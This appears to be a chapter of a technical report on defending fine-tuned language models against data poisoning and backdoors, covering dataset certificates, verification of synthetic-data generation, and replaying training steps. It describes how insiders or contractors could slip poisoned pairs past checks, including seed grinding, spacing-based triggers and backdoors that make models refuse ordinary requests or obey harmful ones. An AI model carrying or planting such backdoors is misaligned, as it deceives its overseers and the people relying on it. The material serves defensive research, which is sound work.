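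Slow poisoning spreads the suspect data over several months. In the cumulative-sum example, the chart was last at zero in cycle 3, so engineers would return to that version and examine the data from cycles 4 to 7. The last zero only estimates when the attack began, so an earlier version may be safer. If the company also trained on its own assistant's answers, later datasets may contain text from a poisoned version, and retraining on them could bring the behaviour back.

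None of this is possible unless the company has kept every released version's weights, the exact dataset for each cycle with the source of each pair, the training program and its settings, and the detector's past readings. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when a language model is in use, investigators can reconstruct an incident only from logs that already exist. Their list of threats includes a compromised update system and tampering with the model repository.

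Storing old versions of a model this size is cheap. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of monthly versions fits on an ordinary laptop drive, and the 50,000 pairs would add perhaps 100 megabytes. Retraining costs more. With an alarm in 2.4% of cycles and six extra runs per alarm, the search would add about 15% to the long-run cost of fine-tuning, not counting staff time and the control runs. A rollback also removes improvements that customers have started to use and restores the old version's bugs.

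## Hashes, signatures and logs for datasets

Engineers who return to July's dataset after an alarm in October need to know that it hasn't changed since training. A saved copy doesn't prove this, because an intruder who can edit the files can often edit the records about them too. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that someone can delete, rewrite or regenerate ordinary training logs afterwards without leaving evidence. A hash stored next to the data has the same weakness, since the intruder can change a training pair, recompute the hash and overwrite the old value. A dataset certificate makes such tampering harder by adding a signature and an entry in a public log.

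### Building a certificate

For July's 50,000 pairs, the company would proceed as follows:

1. Write every pair in one fixed byte format.
2. Attach the pair's source, its licence and a random number, and hash the result. This hash is the pair's leaf.
3. Combine the leaves in a Merkle tree until a single hash, the root, remains.
4. Write a short statement containing the root, the number of pairs and the name "July dataset", and sign it.
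5. Publish the signed statement in an append-only log before training starts.
6. When the training program loads the data, have it recompute the root and stop if the result differs from the published one.

The fixed format matters because a computer can store one pair in many ways, each with a different hash. The fields can come in a different order, a line can end differently, and "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. The format must also mark where each field ends. Otherwise "log" followed by "in now" gives the same bytes as "login" followed by " now". *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training runs, computes its Merkle roots from a fixed format for the same kind of data.

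Including the source in the leaf prevents anyone from later relabelling a contractor's pair as the teacher's. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does this, and also includes a hash describing how the developer preprocessed the example. The random number keeps short records secret. Without it, if a pair's answer could only be "yes" or "no", a reader could hash both possibilities and see which matches the hash revealed by a proof about the neighbouring pair. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a random number to hide committed values the same way.

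In step 6, the program should hash the same copy of the data that it trains on. If it checks the files and then reads them from disk again, an intruder can swap them in between.

### How one changed label changes the root

A tree with four records is small enough to calculate by hand. This example replaces SHA-256 with a toy rule for combining two values, which adds 3 times the left value to 7 times the right value and keeps the last two digits. If someone changes the source label on record 3 from "contractor" to "teacher A", its leaf changes from 85 to 18.

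| Value | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Leaf 2 | 47 | 47 |
| Leaf 3 | 85 | **18** |
| Leaf 4 | 31 | 31 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 combined | 65 | 65 |
| Leaves 3 and 4 combined | 72 | **71** |
| Root | 99 | **92** |

To prove that the original record 3 belongs to the dataset, the company supplies the record and two other values, 31 and 65. The verifier combines 85 with 31 to get 72, then 65 with 72 to get 99, which matches the published root. The verifier never sees the other three records.

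The toy rule has only 100 possible results, so a forger could easily find a different record that gives 85. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, which makes such a search impractical.

July's tree needs 16 levels above the leaves, because 15 levels hold only 32,768 records and 16 hold 65,536. A proof for one pair therefore takes at most 16 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes, while the dataset takes up perhaps 100 megabytes. The complete tree has about 100,000 hashes and takes up 3.2 megabytes.

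After an incident, the company may want to prove that a certain pair was *not* in July's data. It can give a short proof only if it sorted the leaves by their hashes. It then shows two adjacent leaves whose hashes fall on either side of the missing pair's hash.

### What the log adds

An append-only log can be a Merkle tree. The operator signs a new root at regular intervals and can prove that each version of the log contains everything in the previous one. If the operator deletes an earlier entry, that proof becomes impossible. Certificate Transparency, which logs website certificates, works this way. A dishonest operator could still show different people different versions of the log, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

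The log entry shows that the company had chosen the root by a certain date, but not that it had chosen only one. A company could publish ten roots in July, then in December reveal whichever dataset looks best. An auditor should therefore ask about every July entry under the company's name.

Each part of the certificate catches a different kind of tampering:

| Tampering | What reveals it |
|---|---|
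| Someone edits, adds or removes a pair after signing | The recomputed root doesn't match |
| Someone substitutes another dataset with its own root | The company's signature is missing |
| Someone loads June's dataset, which has a valid signature | The signed statement names the wrong month |
| Someone with the key creates a certificate in October and dates it July | The log has no such entry from July |

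These checks apply to the stored records. They don't prove that the training was done correctly, a limitation that *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges in its own design. For this reason, some researchers want proofs of the training itself.

### The mislabelled trucks

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposed a certificate of this kind for a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings from intersections in Melbourne, of which 84% are of cars and 2.7% are of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the truck recordings used for training. Over three training runs, the models misclassified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

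Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this attack. If trucks make up 2.7% of the test set, misclassifying every truck lowers accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Dahme's numbers have some problems. If the clean model recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet Dahme found no drop. Perhaps the clean model already mistook many trucks for buses, but the paper doesn't report that model's accuracy on trucks. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks in a larger version of the attack, although the training set had only about 182.

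Each leaf in Dahme's defence combines a recording's identifier and label with hashes of the sound file and the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies that the network takes as input. The developer signs the root, publishes it in a log, and has the training program stop if the data doesn't match it. An intruder who relabels 48 truck recordings afterwards changes 48 leaves and the root, so training doesn't start. Dahme shows the program's error message for a poisoned dataset but reports no other test of the defence.

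However, the developer builds this tree only after the recordings have been labelled and turned into spectrograms. Dahme lists a compromised labelling firm among the possible attackers. If that firm labels 48 trucks as cars, the tree commits to the wrong labels and every later check passes. Dahme also wants each stage of the process to sign its output, which would catch an intruder who edits the labels on their way from the firm, but not a firm that signs false labels.

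Measuring accuracy separately for each vehicle type would reveal the attack whether it came before or after signing, as long as the test labels are correct. Dahme includes this check in the paper's comparison of defences, yet oddly concludes that only cryptographic defences are reliable.

### Poisoned sources, stolen keys and authorised insiders

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider can tamper with a model between training and publication. The same reasoning applies to data, so the company could build one tree from all 60,000 pairs as soon as the teacher generates them and another from the 50,000 that remain after filtering. If the filter leaves those pairs unchanged, the company can prove that each of them appears in the larger tree. This would prevent an insider from adding pairs during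 filtering, but not from removing them, and it would not catch poison generated by the teacher.

Someone who steals the signing key can produce a valid certificate for any dataset. The SolarWinds attack, which CoSAI gives as an example of leaked keys, is a better example of tampering before signing. Intruders altered SolarWinds' software during the build, and the company then signed it as usual.

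Avoiding long-lived keys reduces the risk of key theft. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the signer logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that expires soon afterwards. According to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a public log. An intruder who takes over the account can still sign, but the company can notice a signature it didn't make if someone watches the log.

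An employee with the right to sign is harder to guard against. The company can require signatures from two people, which forces an insider to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Otherwise, a signature mainly records who is responsible. CoSAI describes signatures as claims by a named party. Users decide whose claims to accept and can trust a signer less after a false claim, but only once somebody has discovered that it was false.

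### Datasets made of links

Many of the large image datasets of the past decade are lists of web addresses with captions. Their maintainers don't store the images because doing so would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the maintainers saw them.

This delay makes split-view poisoning possible. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have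 poisoned. They also looked for earlier attacks of this kind and found none; the most suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who had replaced its images with advertisements.

Their remedy is for maintainers to publish a hash of each image and for download programs to discard any image that doesn't match. At the time, only two of the ten datasets had such hashes. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each of those two, and only one script per dataset checked the hashes.

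One version of LAION-5B included hashes, but they covered the text of the URL and caption, so a replaced image would still have passed. Hashes computed on release day could also have certified poisoned images in COYO-700M. Collecting that dataset had taken almost a year, so by its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they saw. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

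Users still have to trust the maintainers, who could send different lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the lists in something like Certificate Transparency, so everyone can check that they received the same list.

### When a harmless change breaks the match

Hash checking protects well against replaced images but also rejects many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of a dataset with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of those images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A downloader that required matching hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what was available, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded their pictures. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

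Text has the same problem. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspect that cryptographic methods may be mostly limited to information with one unique form, such as timestamps, because they require an exact match.

That seems too pessimistic for a company that wants to know whether its own files have changed, since it needs an exact match. The limit matters more when the company compares data from different places. If it uses a list of hashes to block known poisoned pairs from future datasets, an attacker can get past the list by adding a space to a pair. A proof that a pair is absent from July's dataset also doesn't rule out a paraphrase of it.

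The company should certify the exact bytes of the dataset. If it converted the text to lowercase and removed extra spaces before hashing, an insider could add a trigger made of unusual capitals or spacing without changing the root. The company can keep a second set of hashes, computed from the simplified text, for finding near-copies.

### What the official guidance recommends

In May 2025, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published joint guidance with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers most of the steps above. It tells organisations to:

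- check incoming data for malicious or inaccurate material, then sign it on arrival;
- have each person who changes the data sign the new version;
- use signature methods that should withstand quantum computers;
- record changes in a signed, append-only database;
- verify the database's certificate at every training run, and if it fails, stop the training and audit the whole database.

For datasets made of links, the agencies adopt Carlini's remedy and add that maintainers should periodically download the data again to look for changes.

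The guidance accepts that organisations may have to delete old material from an append-only database. A Merkle tree allows this. If a customer asks the company to erase a pair, the company can delete the text and its random number but keep the leaf, so anyone can still compute the same root.

The agencies also say that hashes don't help with data from a general web crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. For such data, they suggest accepting, for example, an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that can't check this data properly not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. They also want data suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, though the buyer has to rely on the supplier's word and tests for this.

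Their advice on telling poisoning from ordinary drift is less convincing. They say that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, but slow poisoning would also change performance slowly.

### Signing in practice

Developers have adopted signatures for finished models faster than for training data. In April 2025, a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. The tool works with models of any format or size and accepts Sigstore identities as well as ordinary keys (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*).

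The tool lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list, so a user who needs only some of the files can check just those. The tool stores the list as an in-toto statement, a software security format for signed claims about files, known as supply-chain attestations. The format can also record which inputs and process produced a model, or what score the model got on a test. For example, a developer could sign a statement that July's model came from the dataset with July's root.

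NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the signing format. CoSAI says that the same approach can work for datasets "once the software components are in place".

CoSAI doesn't report how many users check the signatures on the models they download. The two image datasets in Carlini's study that already had hashes suggest that many users won't check unless the download program does it automatically.

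## Proving which model generated the data

A contractor can hash, sign and log July's 50,000 pairs even if it generated them with a cheaper teacher model than the one named in the signed statement. Synthetic data comes from a computation that anyone with the same model, prompt and random numbers can run again. A buyer can do little to check photographs or real support tickets, because nobody can repeat the events that produced them. A contractor who wants to keep the model private can try to prove that the computation ran as declared.

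### What to record for each pair

Both approaches need a record of everything that determined the output. For each pair, the contractor writes down:

- the hash of the teacher's weights;
- the full prompt, including any standing instructions placed before it;
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, and the number format in which the model ran;
- the seed, which is the number from which the computer derives its random choices;
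- the version of the filter that accepted the pair;
- the time, and a signature over all of the above.

The company can include this record in the pair's leaf of the Merkle tree.

The contractor shouldn't choose the seed. A dishonest contractor could generate 1,000 answers to one prompt with different seeds and submit the one that happens to recommend switching off logging. The record would be accurate, and a replay would confirm it. To prevent this, the company can fix the prompts and then announce a random number from which both sides calculate every seed.

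The auditor should also rerun the recorded version of the filter on the 60,000 original pairs and check whether it removes the same 10,000. A commitment to all the original pairs doesn't stop an insider from removing those that warn against switching off logging.

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated their training data because of subliminal learning. They note that a trait passes from teacher to student this way only if both come from the same base model. A company can therefore use the record to decide which data to inspect most closely, starting with any that a model generated to train its own successor.

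Some image generators already attach a simpler record in the form of signed metadata, but this is only a claim by whoever holds the signing key. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reports that Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E automatically add such metadata to mark an image as generated.

### Why an exact comparison fails

Regenerating a random sample of pairs and comparing the text is an unreliable check, because the same model often produces different text from the same prompt. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR*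 cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always picking the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too.

A company that runs the teacher itself can remove most of this variation. Some software gives identical results however many requests the server combines, as long as the model, the program and the type of GPU stay the same. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another method, in which the server generates text at full speed, then checks it and redoes any tokens that don't match. The auditor can then require an exact match, but needs to allow a tolerance if contractors use different machines.

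The auditor can also save time by checking the finished text instead of regenerating it. A model generates text one token at a time, but it can compute its predictions for every position in a finished text in a single pass. *DiFR* puts the speedup at three to five times in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on text generated by untrusted computers, puts it at up to 100 times.

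### Setting a tolerance

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the generating machine saves the 128 largest activations from the teacher's last layer every 32 tokens. It saves the largest because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes only 258 bytes. The auditor runs the text through the teacher and compares the resulting activations with the saved ones. The text passes if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents (which give each number's rough size) differ and the mantissas (which give its digits) are close.

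In tests on different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67, and runs with a different model had at least 125. The limits classified every run correctly, but Ong and colleagues chose them after studying these same measurements, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new data. They also expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and that might be all an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in the teacher.

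A bigger problem for training data is that, as *DiFR* points out, matching activations show only that the teacher processed the text, not that it generated it. A contractor could write a poisoned answer by hand, run it through the right teacher and submit a fingerprint that matches perfectly.

*DiFR*'s own method closes this gap by using the seed. Many language model servers choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same noise. The auditor then measures how far the submitted token falls short of the highest total:

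margin = highest total − total of the submitted token

Suppose the answer so far is "Keep logging", and the temperature is 1:

| Next token | Teacher's score | Noise from the seed | Total | Margin if submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| enabled | 4.60 | 0.68 | 5.28 | 0.02 |
| off | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 3.40 |

Rounding could easily turn "on" into "enabled", but it could hardly produce "off".

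In *DiFR*'s experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The auditor sets the alarm level from honest runs on trusted machines. With false alarms limited to 1%, 300 tokens were enough for near-perfect detection (an AUC above 0.999) of a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Detecting a milder shortcut, storing some intermediate values in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method's standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs of one Qwen model came from two types of GPU. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead sets its tolerance by measuring how far each run strays from an idealised run in full precision.

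Most of these tests average over many tokens, which suits a buyer who suspects the contractor used the wrong teacher throughout. But a poisoner might change one word in each of 500 answers, which would barely move the average. To catch this, the auditor should look at the largest margin in each pair. The limit on that margin has to be strict, because a 1% false alarm rate per pair would flag about 500 harmless pairs in July's dataset.

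If 500 of the 50,000 pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 50 are poisoned, the chance is 26%. But the company may be able to check every pair instead. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that standard software processes 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. At that speed, all 50,000 pairs, at about 500 tokens each, would take 47 minutes.

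Prime Intellect has already used a check of this kind on a synthetic dataset. In June 2025, the company invited anyone with suitable hardware to help generate reasoning examples with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528. Its *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) says that a second version of TOPLOC would ensure honest computation. The company later reported that more than 1,250 GPUs had joined in three days.

### Attestation by secure hardware

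A replay requires an auditor who has the teacher's weights and is allowed to see the prompts. If the contractor keeps these secret, secure hardware can provide an attestation, a signed statement about which program ran on which inputs. The hardware hashes the generating program when it starts. The program then hashes the teacher's weights, generates the pairs and computes their Merkle root. The hardware signs both hashes and the root with a key from the manufacturer. The company checks the signature and compares the hashes with the declared ones.

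This adds little overhead because the model runs almost as usual. On Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a large language model typically slows down by a few per cent, mostly because data is encrypted on its way to and from the GPU. Developers are also interested in using the technology to keep information secret. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

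Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation requires particular GPUs, doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and just moves the trust to the chip maker. The buyer depends on the maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing or power use. In 2018, researchers used a side-channel attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Anyone with such a key could sign a statement about a run that never happened. Intel released fixes, but a contractor who owns the machine has plenty of time to look for another weakness.

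The company also has to inspect the attested program. If the program accepts prompts without recording them, a contractor can prompt the correct teacher model to recommend switching off logging and still get a valid attestation.

### Proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier does not have to trust a chip maker. The prover expresses the teacher's whole computation as equations between integers, commits to the intermediate values and uses random challenges to show that the equations hold. The verifier needs a commitment to the weights but not the weights themselves. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

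Solberg compares three systems, each running on one GPU:

| System | Model | Tokens processed | Proving time | Time per token | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s | 0.39 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 253 s | 0.015 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 24,576 | 223 s | 0.009 s | Yes |

FlashProve, from Anthropic, handles by far the largest model, Maverick, though Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve's time per token also makes it look faster than it is. By Solberg's account, its default proof checks only one output token for every 1,024 tokens processed, so each checked token takes about nine seconds. An optional mode checks every token in a stored answer, but to a looser standard. Neither mode checks random sampling. Solberg's own system, Sable,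 checks every generated token, where the answer stops, and sampling from an agreed seed.

These times are far shorter than a common estimate of proof times, which seems to be wrong. Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM would need 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and another 18 days to check the proof, and *DiFR* repeats the figures with different labels. The figures come from multiplying 986 seconds and 803 seconds by 2,000 tokens, but according to Solberg, the 986 seconds are needed only once per model and the 803 seconds cover 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a smaller Llama model and also found that checking is quick, at 2.36 seconds.

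At Sable's speed, proving all of July's dataset would take one GPU about four and a half days and cost about $270. The proofs would take up about 350 gigabytes, compared with 100 megabytes for the data, and checking them would take one processor core 11 hours. These estimates assume that short pairs need as much time and storage per token as the 4,096-token texts Solberg tested. Lim and Yong (2026) show in *Seal, Then Sample* that packing can help with short texts. Proving 12 requests to a small model separately would have taken 6.5 times as long as proving them together.

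The proofs apply to an integer version of the teacher, which differs slightly from the original. Sable's integer version matches the original's most likely token at 86.3% of positions and scores 81.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with the original's 83.2%. Song considers this a fundamental flaw for a commercial service, because customers use the original model. It matters less for synthetic data, because the company can name the integer version as the teacher and generate July's pairs with it.

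Other systems save time by proving only part of the computation. Lim and Yong split a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 chunks and committed to the values between them. They then proved the first chunk, the last chunk and three random others in 1,259 seconds. A single false chunk among the middle 161 therefore had a 3 in 161 chance of being caught, or about 2%.

The random choice of chunks also has to come from outside the prover's control. If the prover derives it from the commitments, a dishonest prover can keep changing them until the choice misses the false chunks. Even if 80 of the 161 chunks were false, three random picks would miss them all about one time in eight. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, each attempt to get a favourable choice took 12.5 milliseconds.

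Song's method checks samples of the original floating-point computation, so it doesn't need an integer version. It is designed to catch providers who save money, and by default it lets them replace just under half of the tokens in every answer. Song says it doesn't protect against small changes to the output. That is a serious gap for training data, because changing one token can turn "on" into "off".

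### Artificial tables

When the hospital releases invented patient records, an outsider can't replay the generation without seeing the private table. A proof that the records came from that table also doesn't show that they protect the patients' privacy. The usual standard is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing any one person's record change the probability of any possible output by at most a fixed factor, written e^ε.

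A simple method counts the patients in each combination of age group and diagnosis, adds random noise to every count, and draws invented patients in proportion to the results. A smaller ε requires more noise. The hospital could prove that it used this method as follows:

1. It commits to the private table and to a secret random number.
2. An outside auditor publishes a second random number. The two numbers together determine all the noise and the random draws.
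3. The hospital runs the declared program and publishes the artificial table.
4. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the program, given the committed table and both numbers, produces exactly the published table.

The auditor and the hospital both have to contribute to the noise. Otherwise, an auditor who knew all of it could subtract it and recover the true counts, or a hospital that chose it alone could try thousands of numbers until the death rate looked good. The proof still doesn't show that the private table is accurate, because the hospital could commit to a false one.

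Researchers have built the main parts of such a system. VerDP, a 2015 research system, could prove that noisy statistics came from a committed private dataset, but it answered queries about the data and didn't generate tables. More elaborate tables come from a neural network trained on the private records, so the hospital would have to prove both training and generation and link the two proofs. In 2025, Balan and colleagues found proofs for individual steps of this kind but no system that connected them from raw data to output.

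### Statistical evidence after the fact

If nobody kept records, an investigator can still look for statistical signs of where the data came from. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainProVe, a test for the owner of an image generator who suspects that someone trained a model on the generator's pictures without permission. The test relies on the idea that two models trained for the same task on similar data should perform similarly on new data. With four image generators, including Stable Diffusion, it identified the source of a suspect model's training data with more than 99% accuracy.

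That is useful in a dispute, but much weaker evidence than a generation record. The test assesses a whole model, so it can't show which generator made a particular image. As with alarms about updates, many of its positive results could be false if misuse were rare. A generator with a rarely used backdoor would probably also produce almost the same mix of images as a clean one, so TrainProVe would have little basis for telling them apart.

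### The right teacher, already compromised

Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass secret loyalties to its successors through the data it writes for them. Replay, secure hardware and proofs of inference would not reveal this. Suppose an insider planted a backdoor in the teacher in May, and the company committed to the teacher's weights in June. A replay of July's data would reproduce any poisoned answers token for token, the secure hardware would sign the correct hash, and the proof of inference would be valid.

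The company therefore has to test the teacher for backdoors as carefully as it tests the assistant. If it finds the backdoor in October, engineers can at least use the generation records to identify which pairs in each month's dataset came from that teacher and retrain without them.

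## Re-running parts of training to check the declared data

A certificate for July's dataset is of little use if the company trained July's assistant on something else. The training program can compare the dataset's root with the published one, but the engineer who launches the job may be able to remove that check or keep training after the certified data runs out. The company therefore needs evidence about the training run.

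Training, like text generation, is a computation that somebody else can repeat. It consists of many small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of pairs, works out how to adjust every weight so that the model does slightly better on them, and makes the adjustment. If July's training goes through the 50,000 pairs twice in batches of ten, it takes 10,000 steps. The company's security team could audit it as follows:

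1. The trainer commits to the dataset, the order in which the program will use the pairs, and the settings, such as the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment).
2. During training, the program regularly saves the model's weights and commits to each saved version.
3. After the run, the auditor picks some steps at random.
4. For each of these steps, the auditor loads the version saved just before it, trains on the declared batch, and compares the result with the version saved just after it.

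The auditor must choose which training steps to re-run after the trainer has committed to everything. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could falsify only the steps that nobody will check.

### How many steps to repeat

The calculation is the same as for finding a rare behaviour with random prompts. If a share *f* of the steps is false and the auditor repeats *k* random steps, the chance of picking at least one false step is

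1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| False steps out of 10,000 | Chance of catching one with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | over 99.99% | 59 |
| 100 (1%) | 95% | 299 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 78% | 598 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 26% | 2,995 |

An attacker is therefore less likely to be caught by concentrating the poisoned data in fewer steps. If the engineer swaps 500 poisoned pairs into the run, one per batch, 500 steps are false and 300 checks will almost certainly find one. Filling whole batches with the same pairs makes only 50 steps false.

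The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false step they check. If they recognise only half of them, *f* is effectively halved, and 300 checks catch a 1% falsification 78% of the time.

It also assumes the auditor can check any single step, which requires saved versions of the model from immediately before and after that step. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 gigabytes per version, saving all 10,000 versions would take 160 terabytes. Saving every hundredth version takes 1.6 terabytes, but the auditor then has to repeat 100 steps at a time. If all the false steps fall within one of the 100 segments, an auditor who repeats ten segments has a 10% chance of finding them.

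### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a check of this kind to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check work done by untrusted computers. The trainer keeps a log of saved weights, the batches used between them, hashes of the data, and the training settings. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random, then repeats the segments in which the weights changed most. Weight changes in honest training tend to be small, and Jia and colleagues expected errors in a fake log to be easiest to detect where the changes were large.

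Checking the steps where the weights change most makes less sense against poisoning, because an insider has no reason to put the poison there. VeriML, a system from the same year, has the trainer commit to every step and then checks a random selection of them, according to *ReplayAudit* (2026).

A model that starts from another model's weights needs a training log for the original model too. The software company fine-tunes a pre-trained model, so even a perfect log of July's fine-tuning would not show whether the pre-trained model already had a backdoor.

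*SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers showed a dishonest trainer could forge logs that pass the original check with less work than honest training takes. Later schemes give the trainer fewer choices and add other tests.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. The scheme should catch a trainer who lies about the data, even if the lie takes more computation than honest training. The trainer has to compute the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples and one small number the trainer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one example gives a completely different order. The scheme also works for a series of datasets, with a new seed for each, which suits monthly retraining.

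To check that the saved versions came from the declared data in the declared order, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. They compare losses, where a model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text:

memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

For one pair from July's dataset, the numbers might look like this:

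| Saved version | Loss on held-out texts | Loss on the pair | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the pair's segment | 2.50 | 2.52 | −0.02 |
| Just after it | 2.48 | 2.35 | 0.13 |
| Much later | 2.40 | 2.36 | 0.04 |

Memorisation jumps by 0.15 in the segment that contained the pair, then fades. If the trainer invented a saved version or used different data, the jump should be missing or appear in the wrong place.

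The same measurements give a rough upper limit on how much declared data the trainer skipped. The auditor takes the change in memorisation for each held-out text and finds the value that 10% of these changes fall below. If the trainer skipped all the declared pairs, about 10% of their changes should fall below that value too. If only 2% do, the trainer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the pairs.

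Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, saving a version every 1,000 steps. Using 1% of the training data, they could tell honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. The tests would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Memorisation was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, but seemed to weaken towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

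However, the memorisation test can't find *extra* data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Repeating a segment reveals even small amounts of extra data, and a large addition to one segment also causes a visible jump in the weights. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would probably escape both checks. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, so it would offer limited protection against 500 extra pairs.

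### Proof-of-Training-Steps

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proof-of-Training-Steps, a check designed for this kind of insider. The auditor repeats a step as soon as the trainer reports it, so poisoning can be detected before the run ends.

The auditor saves time by repeating the step only for the model's last layer, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program computes all of a step's adjustments from the same starting weights, so the auditor can leave the earlier layers unchanged and still get the right result for the last one. The auditor then measures the distance between the two versions of that layer. The limit on this distance is based on the distances found in repeated honest runs, which show how much variation is normal.

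Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four small models and tried two attacks. One made the model refuse ordinary requests that contained a trigger, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. The table shows how often the first attack worked when the request contained the trigger.

| Model | No poison | 10% of the batch poisoned | 25% poisoned | Poison rate at which the last layer's distance clearly rose |
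|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.2% | 56.4% | 88.1% | 50% |
| Falcon 3, 1 billion | 2.5% | 42.7% | 69.8% | about 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 15.7% | 69.3% | about 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5% | 24.5% | 84.1% | about 10% |

The last layer was least informative for Llama, the model that learned the backdoor most easily. Checking up to five more layers made lower poison rates detectable in Llama too, but required more computation. The check took less time than the training step, about a third as long in the best case.

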